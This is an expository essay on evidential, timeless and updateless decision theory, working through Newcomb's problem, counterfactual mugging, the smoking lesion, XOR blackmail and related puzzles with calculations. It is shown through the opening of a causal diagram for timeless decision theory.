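# Evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory, and the situations in which each recommends a costly act

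## Predictors, copies and the choice between acts and policies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. The competing theories agree on most everyday decisions but disagree in a small set of problems where someone can predict the agent's choice, or where another agent reasons in exactly the same way and so makes the same choice. Evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory are three rules that do well in some of these problems, often better than the standard rule, causal decision theory (CDT). Each also recommends, in some situation, an act that appears to give up money or even the agent's life for nothing.

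The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The other two grew out of discussions on the website LessWrong. Wei Dai first stated the updateless theory there in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched the timeless theory days later in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky then wrote a longer account, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

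### Expected utility and conditional probability

All these theories start from the rule that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants it, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

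That sum used the same probability of rain for both acts. One could instead use the conditional probability of rain given the act, which is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the act:

P(rain | umbrella) = P(rain and umbrella) / P(umbrella)

Suppose that it rained on 60 of 100 past walks, and that the walker carried an umbrella on 50 of them, 45 of which were wet. The probability of rain is then 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 with the umbrella and 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3 without it. Umbrellas do not cause rain, but the walker may respond to damp air without noticing. If the expected values are calculated with these conditional probabilities, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 against 5 for taking it, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it.

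The evidential theory uses the conditional probability, so it ranks acts by what they indicate as well as by what they do. CDT counts only what the act brings about. Carrying the umbrella has no effect on the weather, so the chance of rain stays at 0.6 and the umbrella comes along. (Evidential theorists have an answer to cases like this one, which turns on what the walker can notice about her own inclinations.)

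### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that divided decision theorists, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a convenient version and presents a successor to the timeless and updateless theories.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. Before leaving, it put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if it expected her to take only that box. Dollars here stand for utility, so every dollar is worth the same to her.

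| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out several conditions of the problem that matter more than they seem to. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the agent deliberates, and she then has ample time to think. If she deliberated first, her thinking might influence the prediction, and the theories would differ much less. She plays only once, so she has no reputation to build. Nothing she knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, gives her reason to think the predictor is less accurate in her case.

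The forecast's accuracy, however, matters little. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) calculated that the conflict arises as soon as the agent thinks the forecast is more than 50.05% reliable.

The evidential theory recommends taking one box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. CDT recommends taking both. Write p for the probability that the closed box is full. Nothing the agent does now can alter its contents, so p is the same whichever act she considers:

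- taking one box: p × $1,000,000
- taking both: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so she does not need to know p. This is the dominance argument. If one act is better than another in every state of the world, and the choice does not causally influence which state obtains, the agent should choose the better act.

An agent who reasons this way is easy to predict, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty. She usually gets $1,000, while those who take one box usually get $1 million. Causal decision theorists typically reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, as an eccentric might reward people for believing that the sky is green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, some of them can also concede that before the predictor comes along, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box,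 even though taking one box is irrational when the time arrives. Yudkowsky notes that every theory in the dispute would approve of an irrevocable resolution to take one box if it were made early enough to cause the predictor to fill the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance gives CDT no independent support. Comparing the two rows of the table within a single column means imagining that the act changes while the forecast stays the same, which is just how CDT imagines alternatives. If the match between act and forecast is held fixed instead, an agent who switches from one box to two loses almost $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the dominance argument presupposes the causal way of comparing acts, but the argument remains intuitively appealing. In Yudkowsky's version, a friend can see into the closed box from behind but cannot signal. Whatever the friend sees, she knows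 that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed one alone.

Not every defender of taking both boxes relies on the principle. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to it and argue for two boxes on other grounds. Neal also favours two boxes for any predictor that could be built today. He makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts, because the agent could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and her choice might determine what is in the box.

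### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares give it the payoffs of Newcomb's problem:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
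| Agent defects | agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

The other player here is a copy, an agent who runs the same decision procedure on the same information. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason alike.

An agent who follows CDT defects. Her choice does not affect the copy's, so she treats the copy's choice as fixed but unknown, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically and defects too. Each leaves with $1,000, when both could have had $1 million by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the copy is cooperating but does not cause the copy to cooperate.

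Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In both, the agent can take a sure thousand, and a million depends on something she cannot affect, either a forecast or another prisoner's choice. He pointed out that the best way to forecast what someone will do would be to build a replica, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner is a replica of sorts, though usually a poor one. Lewis would have taken the thousand in both problems, however alike the two prisoners were. He also used the equivalence to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

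### Branches and policies

So far the agent has chosen without learning anything first. Often she does learn something before choosing, and then one might evaluate either the act in front of her or the whole plan it belongs to.

A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. Wei Dai wrote it as a short computer program with two branches, one for each way the situation can unfold. The agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks her for the $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads.

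```
fair coin
├── heads (1/2): the predictor asks for $100
│   ├── the agent pays ................... ends with $0
│   └── the agent refuses ................ ends with $100
└── tails (1/2): the predictor asks for nothing
    ├── it forecasts "pays on heads" ..... ends with $10,100
    └── it forecasts "refuses on heads" .. ends with $100
```

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Here only one observation calls for an act, so the only two policies are to pay and to refuse. If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth $100. With these sums, paying is still worth more under a much less accurate predictor, as long as the chance of getting the $10,000 is more than one percentage point higher for someone who would pay than for someone who would refuse.

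If the coin lands heads, the agent sees the result and the predictor asks her to pay. She has $100 if she refuses and nothing if she pays, and she will receive no further payment either way. The policy that was best beforehand therefore requires her to take the worst act available once the coin has landed heads.

Whether she pays depends on what she does with the observation. If she follows the textbook procedure and updates on what she has seen, her probability for tails drops to zero and she refuses. An updateless agent still uses the probabilities she held before the toss, which give tails one half, so she pays. The pseudonymous AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, draws trees in which updating greys out every branch that the observation excludes, while the updateless rule leaves them all in colour.

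MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that switching from acts to policies is not enough on its own to change an agent's choice. An agent who compares policies after updating on what she sees will normally choose as she would have by comparing acts. She also has to evaluate the policies without that update.

They also find that an agent who evaluates policies without updating, but who still counts only physical causes, still defects against her copy, because her policy has no more physical influence on the other room than her act has. There are therefore two separate disputes, one about whether observations should narrow the range of branches that count, and the other about whether the agent may treat a forecast, or a copy's choice, as varying with her own.

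### Two kinds of costly branch

A branch is costly for a theory if the theory recommends an act there that pays less than another available act, with everything else in the branch held fixed. The heads branch above is costly for the updateless theory, because the act it recommends there pays $100 less than the alternative. Holding everything else fixed is the causal way of comparing acts, which is itself in dispute, so a costly branch doesn't show that a theory is mistaken, though it is where critics will object.

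Evidential decision theory sometimes recommends a costly act that is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to cause it. In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) identifies this pattern as confounding, where a common cause produces a correlation between two things. An agent who follows the simplest form of evidential theory gives up the pleasure of smoking because abstaining would be evidence that she is healthy, even though it does not improve her health. A sharper case is XOR blackmail, in which a predictor sends a householder a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends it only under conditions which guarantee that a householder who receives the letter has a sound house if she pays and a termite infestation if she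 refuses. The evidential agent pays, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

In other cases, an agent pays even though it already knows its situation and paying would tell it nothing new. Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will rescue him only if convinced that he will pay $1,000 in the city. Once he reaches the city, he is safe and gains nothing by paying. But if he were the sort of person who refuses at that point, the driver would almost certainly have left him behind. In the transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are see-through, and the predictor supplies the million if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees both full would get $1,000 more by taking both. However, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent who would take both receives $11,000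 on average, and that a binding commitment to leave the thousand whenever the million is there raises this to $990,010.

The two sorts of payment differ in what a policy of paying was worth beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent binding commitments in advance. She would gladly commit to taking one box, provided the commitment took effect before the forecast. She would refuse to commit to never smoking, because that would deprive her of the pleasure without changing her risk of cancer. The hitchhiker's policy of paying saves his life, but a policy of paying the termite blackmailer fails in the same way as the commitment not to smoke, since it changes which letters arrive and not which houses have termites.

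Some payments that a good policy requires are easier to accept than others. The hitchhiker who pays has already been rescued, and the agent facing two full boxes still gets a million dollars. The agent who hands over $100 on heads gets nothing in return, because the $10,000 would have been paid only if the coin had landed tails.

The original Newcomb problem fits neither description neatly. Leaving the visible $1,000 is costly by the definition above, and a causal theorist will call it paying for good news about a box that is already full or empty. But a policy of leaving it was clearly worth adopting before the forecast, which is not true of giving up smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the predictor, which, unlike a lesion, models the agent's reasoning and acts on the result.

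## Evidential decision theory: choosing the act that would be the best news

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the predictor and the lesion alike. In both cases, the agent's act is a sign of something she cannot influence, and under EDT an act's value depends on everything it is a sign of. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Arif Ahmed (2021) summarizes the theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

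### The formula

Write x for what the agent has observed, a for an act open to her and V for the payoff. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, EDT recommends the act with the highest value of

E(V | observation = x, act = a)

which is the payoff she should expect given both the observation and the act. The observation counts in full, so branches that it rules out get no weight. She then supposes the act in the same way as she would take in a piece of news.

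In Newcomb's problem she has observed nothing that bears on the closed box, so only the act matters:

- taking one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares once print the first figure as $999,000, which is a slip. They give $990,000 for the same sum elsewhere.)

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that EDT and CDT differ only in how they weight facts that the act does not influence, such as what is already in the box. CDT uses the unconditional probability of those facts, while EDT uses their probability given the act.

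Calculating a probability "given that I take both boxes" requires dividing by the probability of taking both boxes. If the agent is certain she won't take both, that probability is zero, so the formula can't assign the act a value to compare with the alternatives.

### The case for leaving causes out

Ahmed admits that the theory is "stranger and more austere than you might expect", since most people assume that advice about what to do must mention what one's acts bring about. But Ahmed also argues, according to Weirich's (2015) review of his *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, that EDT is the simpler theory because it needs no information about causal relations. An agent needs to know how likely things are given her acts, but not which of those likelihoods reflect her influence.

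*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She draws a table with one column for passing and one for failing. In each column she is better off not having studied, because she has had more fun, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she shouldn't study, since studying makes passing more likely. The traditional remedy is to allow only tables whose columns are independent of the acts. EDT lets her keep her table because it weights each column by its probability given the act. Suppose passing is worth 10 and the fun is worth 2, and her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not. Studying then scores 9, and not studying scores 4 + 2 = 6.

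CDT also tells her to study, but she must first work out that studying influences the grade. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that the evidential formula gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possibilities, while many causal theories work only once the agent has found the right division.

The student's table is also relevant to the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning misleads her. Causal theorists say this is because her act influences the result. According to Weirich, Ahmed holds that dominance applies only where the states are *evidentially* independent of the acts, and the contents of Newcomb's closed box are not evidentially independent of the choice. So an evidentialist can accept a dominance principle and still take one box.

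In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself, an evidential agent expects $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so she cooperates. If the other prisoner is an imperfect copy whose choice matches hers with probability r, cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is worth more when r exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold Lewis found for the forecast in Newcomb's problem.

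Ahmed's most striking example, Betting on the Past, has no predictor and no copy in it. Alice is confident that the world is deterministic and that her choice is free all the same. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second of these two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

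If Alice takes the second bet, P is true and she wins $1, but if she takes the first, P is false and she loses $1. EDT therefore recommends the second bet. CDT recommends the first because she cannot now affect the past, and the first bet pays $9 more whatever the past was like. She can tell in advance that following CDT will lose her $1. According to Weirich, causal theorists reply that in her actual situation the second bet would have lost her $10.

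I think most readers will side with Ahmed here, and the example is uncomfortable for anyone who finds EDT's attitude to the past absurd. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Decisions are not about changing the world*, he argues that a deliberating agent always chooses between worlds with different pasts as well as different futures. The past differences are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but Alice does because she has bet money on them.

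Ahmed also has a reply to the complaint that an agent who takes one box leaves money behind. In his Newcomb-Insurance problem, the transparent box is empty and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. Before opening the closed box, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A follower of CDT may take both boxes and bet that the forecast was right, for a total of $25. Taking one box and betting that the forecast was wrong would have brought her $75. Each total is the same whatever the predictor expected, so she is certain to end up $50 worse off. Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her, and that one should judge a sequence of choices by its steps. That position is reasonable, but a causal theorist who takes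 it can no longer treat "you could have done better, whatever the facts were" as a fatal objection in every setting.

### The smoking lesion and the chewing-gum problem

EDT's problems begin with correlations that don't come from a predictor or a copy of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares present the smoking lesion problem with the same numbers as Newcomb's problem. The lesion leads to fatal cancer in 99% of people who have it, and 1% of people without it also get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. In their model, the agent treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion. She therefore expects $990,000 if she abstains and $11,000 if she smokes, so she abstains.

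A follower of CDT smokes, for the same reason that she takes both boxes.

Even a weak correlation can make the evidential agent abstain from smoking. The lesion cuts the chance of survival by 98 percentage points, so she will abstain once smoking raises her probability of having the lesion by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* has a version with chewing gum, in which the act does some good. Gum-chewers die of throat abscesses far more often than other people. It then turns out that many of them carry a gene that causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum, and that the death rates look like this:

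| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Gum protects people whether or not they have the gene. But suppose that 90% of chewers carry the gene and only 10% of non-chewers do. The death rate is then about 81% among chewers and 20% among non-chewers. An agent who does not know whether she has the gene, and who simply conditions on her act, will turn down the gum. She gives up protection, whereas the smoker who abstains loses only a pleasure.

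### The tickle defence and ratification

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that an evidential agent who knows her own desires and beliefs would smoke. A lesion that makes someone choose to smoke presumably does so by affecting what she wants or believes, because a decision rule starts from those. If so, she can notice the craving before she decides. The craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, so choosing to smoke gives her no further bad news.

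Khan sets this out formally, but a concrete example is easier to follow. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people have the lesion. The lesion makes a craving to smoke much more common, and people with the craving usually smoke.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, lesion | 360 | 90 |
| Craving, no lesion | 40 | 10 |
| No craving, lesion | 5 | 45 |
| No craving, no lesion | 45 | 405 |

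In the whole group, 81% of smokers have the lesion and only 25% of abstainers do. But among people with a craving (the top two rows), 90% of both smokers and abstainers have it. An agent who has noticed her craving should therefore put her chance of having the lesion at 90% whether she smokes or not. Statisticians say the craving "screens off" the act from the lesion. Since abstaining is no longer good news, she might as well smoke.

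This is the tickle defence. Its name comes from an imaginary case where the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when Newcomb's box is full. The defence also applies to the walker with the umbrella, who already has evidence of rain once she notices the damp air.

The defence assumes that the agent knows her own beliefs and desires, and that the lesion affects her choice only through them and not, for instance, by distorting her decision rule. Eells thought any other influence would be too small to matter. To block the defence, Yudkowsky and Soares have to construct a rather peculiar agent. The lesion determines whether she likes smoking or slightly dislikes it, and she calculates with that preference but cannot tell which one she has.

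Yudkowsky and Soares, though critics of EDT, concede that this is contrived, call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. They point out that if the agent lives among other followers of EDT, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion. To keep the correlation, we have to suppose that the statistics come from people who decide differently and that nobody has told her so. Much of this objection also applies to the gum problem, because someone who has read the studies and is weighing her evidence is not much like the people in them who chewed because they felt like it.

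Khan points out, however, that the tickle defence also leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the forecast depends only on her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, then taking one box gives her no further evidence about the forecast. An evidentialist who wants the million therefore has to say that the predictor detects something the agent can't learn by introspection. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the defence applies to Newcomb's problem.

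Richard Jeffrey, who founded the theory, proposed a different repair, which he called ratification. The agent should judge her acts by the probabilities she expects to have once she has made up her mind, and choose only an act that still looks best by those probabilities. Suppose she has settled on one box. She is now 99% sure that it is full, so she values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, and her decision fails the test. If she has settled on both boxes, she is 99% sure that the closed one is empty. She then values taking both at $11,000 and taking one at $10,000, so her decision passes. Under ratification, too, she therefore takes both boxes and gives up the million.

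Later writers have tried to explain how an agent might come to know her own mind. In Simon Huttegger's version, which draws on work by Brian Skyrms, the agent keeps revising her probabilities and leans more towards whichever act currently looks better. Khan finds that this makes EDT agree with CDT on Newcomb's problem but causes trouble in a case called Death in Damascus. Death, a reliable predictor, tells the agent that they will meet tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay to flee to Aleppo. Plain EDT sensibly recommends staying and saving the fare, since Death will probably be wherever she goes. In Huttegger's version she may never settle on an answer without further assumptions that Khan considers questionable. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, judge such attempts to patch EDT "largely unsuccessful to date".

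### The cosmic ray problem

These repairs all change what the agent believes she will choose, and EDT is unusually sensitive to such beliefs. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100. If she is certain that she will take the $1, the proviso about zero probabilities excludes the $100 from the comparison, so she takes the $1. Defenders of EDT reply that nobody should be that certain, because a cosmic ray might always hit the agent's brain and make her take the $100.

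Yudkowsky and Soares base their next problem on that reply. An agent must choose between $1 and $100. With some tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes she nearly always takes the $1, she will think a cosmic ray is the most likely reason she would take the $100. Taking the $100 would therefore be evidence that she is about to lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1.

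Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Taking the $100 looks worse than taking the $1 if it implies more than about a 9.9% chance that a ray has struck her, which it does if she puts the probability of choosing the $100 of her own accord below roughly nine in a million. That belief is extreme, but it falls short of certainty. She has no reason to revise it, because she always takes the $1 unless a ray strikes, and when one does, she goes to hospital.

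An agent who starts out expecting to take the $100 is in the opposite position. For her, taking the $1 would be a sign of a ray, so she takes the $100, which confirms her expectation. EDT endorses both habits and gives no basis for choosing between them. A follower of CDT ignores the correlation and takes the $100, and the supposed pattern in her behaviour disappears.

An evidentialist could fairly question the bad belief, since someone who knows that she prefers $100 to $1 would not normally start out almost sure that she will take the $1. So the case seems to me to show that EDT needs an added rule about what an agent may believe about her own future acts, not that an agent with ordinary beliefs will choose badly.

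### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail works on an agent with ordinary beliefs and perfect self-knowledge. The usual version now involves termites, but Soares and Fallenstein's original had an artificial agent that plays the stock market and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million.

A householder has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true, and also forecasts how she would respond to a letter that asks for $1,000. The letter explains the rule for sending it. She receives it if and only if exactly one of these two statements is true:

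1. There are no termites, and she will pay when the letter comes.
2. There are termites, and she will not pay when the letter comes.

("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".) If the forecast never errs, there are four possibilities:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone who pays | letter comes, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| She is someone who refuses | no letter, loses nothing | letter comes, loses $1,000,000 |

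When the letter arrives, she applies the formula. Given that she has the letter and pays, only the top left cell is possible, so she expects −$1,000. Given that she has the letter and refuses, only the bottom right cell is possible and she expects −$1,000,000, so she pays and is relieved to do so.

An imperfect predictor makes little difference. Suppose the forecast is 99% accurate and the rumour has a 10% chance of being true. Once she has the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.1% if she pays, for an expected loss of about $2,100, and 92% if she refuses, for an expected loss of about $917,000.

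The picture changes if one compares the rows of the table before any letter has come. Let t be the probability of termites. With an infallible predictor, the two policies are worth:

- paying: −t × $1,000,000 − (1 − t) × $1,000
- refusing: −t × $1,000,000

The termites cost the same in both lines, so a policy of paying costs an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 with no benefit. Suppose t is 10%, and there are a thousand householders who would pay and a thousand who would refuse. Each group has 100 infested houses. The payers receive 900 letters and pay $900,000 in total, while the refusers receive 100 letters and pay nothing. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, base their case against EDT on the fact that a willingness to pay does not change how often people have termites.

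The evidential agent can do this sum too. If she had to fix her policy before the letter came, EDT would recommend refusing, because at that point her willingness to pay is no evidence about termites. She changes her mind only when she reads the letter. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky describes how a predictor could exploit this by looking for followers of EDT whose houses are sound and writing to every one who can afford $1,000. Writing to people who refuse earns the predictor nothing and gives them a free, reliable warning to call the exterminator.

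She can't use the tickle defence because no hidden cause connects her payment to the termites. In the smoking case, a hidden cause produced both the act and the illness, and once the smoker noticed her craving, smoking gave her no further evidence of illness. Here the payment and the termites are unrelated until the predictor selects which householders to write to, and that selection creates the correlation. (In the same way, if a college admits people who are either clever or athletic but never both, then among its students cleverness is a sign of being unathletic.) Even if she knows all her beliefs and desires, it will still be true that everyone who has the letter and pays has a sound house.

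Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification fails for a similar reason. Even when she knows that she is going to pay, refusing would still mean termites, so she is content with her decision. She would avoid paying if she were certain from the start that she would refuse, since paying would then be excluded from the comparison. But they note, following the philosopher James Joyce, that a theory offers little guidance if it works only for agents who are already convinced of the right answer.

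### Evidentialists who would pay, and some who might not

An evidentialist can accept the result. The householder wants to know what to do now that she has the letter, and among people in her position, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. Ahmed takes this general line. He lists as a feature of EDT that it favours acts that signal good news without causing it, and says he finds EDT defensible on this point. In his view, a person's decision-making is as subject to outside influence as her digestion, and it is a mistake to picture it as acting on the world from outside.

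This reply is consistent, but I find it much weaker here than in Newcomb's problem or in Betting on the Past. People who follow EDT end up with more money in those two cases, but here they have termites just as often and end up with less money. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay do better only because being willing to pay brings letters to people whose houses are sound.

Another response is to dispute that EDT recommends paying. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, starts from the possibility that a predictor forecasts the householder's choice by simulating her. If so, she cannot be sure that she isn't the simulation, as in the exception Neal makes for Newcomb's problem. This makes her reasoning "more updateless", as Treutlein puts it, because she has to reason without knowing where in the problem she is.

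Whether she then refuses depends on how she handles that uncertainty. Suppose that the predictor always shows the letter to one simulated householder, who cares about the real one's money. On one approach, she learns only that somebody has read the letter. That was bound to happen, so the chance of termites stays at t whatever she does, and she refuses. On another approach, she gives a possible situation more weight the more readers of the letter it contains. With t at 10%, the chance of termites is then about 5% if she pays and 18% if she refuses, so she still pays. The simulation argument therefore works as a defence of EDT only if the predictor uses simulations and EDT is combined with a particular view about how to reason when one doesn't know who or where one is.

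Isaacs and Levinstein believe that XOR blackmail does count against EDT, but they wanted a case without an exotic predictor. In their case, captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to release a prisoner or torture him. He then sits in a cell for two rounds, and in each a light flashes green for release or red for torture, matching the coin 90% of the time. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red too. The captors wipe his memory after each round, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

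The captive sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round, where he rigged the light himself and its colour means nothing, so red is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate a chance of 86.7% for someone who pays, in a version that varies the brightness of the lights to avoid a dispute about self-locating beliefs. EDT therefore tells him to pay, as long as he minds torture enough. But the coin has already landed, and the captors torture payers exactly as often as everyone else. Paying only produces more red lights, which makes each one less informative. The tickle defence doesn't change the verdict, because the correlation depends on what he actually does. Isaacs and Levinstein allow that a ratification requirement probably would change it, but they doubt that EDT should have one,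 since such a requirement sometimes forbids every available act.

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news" and that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Ahmed answers that "ostrich" covers several different things. He would reserve the word for someone who tampers directly with her own beliefs, say by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that anything *is* wonderful. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still consider the prisoner foolish.

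They are more forgiving of another case where an evidential agent pays to stay ignorant. In Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the closed box before she chooses, unless she gives them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that the predictor will have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. If she doesn't see them, she will take only the closed box and probably find the million, so she pays. Unlike the prisoner, she gets something for her dollar, because it protects her from a choice she can foresee her later self making. She would rather commit that later self to taking one box and keep the dollar, but she doesn't have that option.

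## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a shared computation

Many people would take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem, but neither EDT nor CDT recommends both.

Nozick later suggested that people mix the two theories, and take one box because the evidential stakes in Newcomb's problem are much larger than the causal ones. Yudkowsky devised a case called Newcomb's Soda to test that idea. A clinical trial gives each subject one of two sodas at random. The first soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second produces one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000. The subjects then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. An evidential agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000,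 so she eats chocolate, although her choice cannot change which soda she drank.

EDT gives the same sums for Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, so anyone who mixes the theories should either take one box and eat chocolate or take both boxes and eat vanilla. Yudkowsky tried the two problems on four friends. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate. No mixture of the theories accounts for the three who chose one box and vanilla, though he admits that four friends are a tiny sample.

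Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to get both answers from a single rule. He kept most of CDT but changed what an agent supposes when she imagines choosing differently.

### Adding a computation to a causal diagram

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causes with diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In one example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Someone who sees that the sidewalk is wet should think rain more likely, unless they wet it themselves by emptying a bucket over it. To calculate the effect of the bucket, Pearl removes the arrows leading into "wet", sets that variable to true and recalculates the variables it affects. CDT evaluates acts in the same way. It removes the arrows leading into the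 agent's act, so changing the act doesn't change its causes or a forecast that someone has already made.

One of Yudkowsky's two additions to these diagrams deals with calculations that nobody has done yet. Suppose that a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has checked every transistor in both machines, and a reliable friend has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each answer a probability of one half.

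According to an ordinary causal diagram, once she knows the complete state of both machines, seeing the display in Mongolia gives her no more information about the one on Neptune. The diagram therefore implies a 25% chance that Mongolia will show 669,186 and Neptune 669,168. But she would rightly refuse to pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if that happens.

She has accounted for every physical cause but doesn't know the answer to the sum, so Yudkowsky adds a node for that answer, with arrows to both displays. The node represents her uncertainty about arithmetic. He warns against reading it as a number located somewhere in space that physically acts on the displays.

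He also distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output depends on its inputs. Multiplying 678 by 987 is a computation, with both the algorithm and the inputs specified, so it has the same output wherever anyone carries it out.

His other addition is to treat the agent's decision as the output of a computation. An ordinary diagram can leave out where her decision comes from, but this causes problems if the same computation runs somewhere else.

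### The diagram for Newcomb's problem

Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy him, put the copy through the experiment and fill the closed box according to what it does. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. The main part of the diagram looks like this:

```
          output of Andy's decision computation
                 │                    │
                 ▼                    ▼
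        the copy's choice     Andy's choice at 8 a.m.
                 │                    │
                 ▼                    │
      contents of closed box          │
                 │                    │
                 └────► payoff ◄──────┘
```

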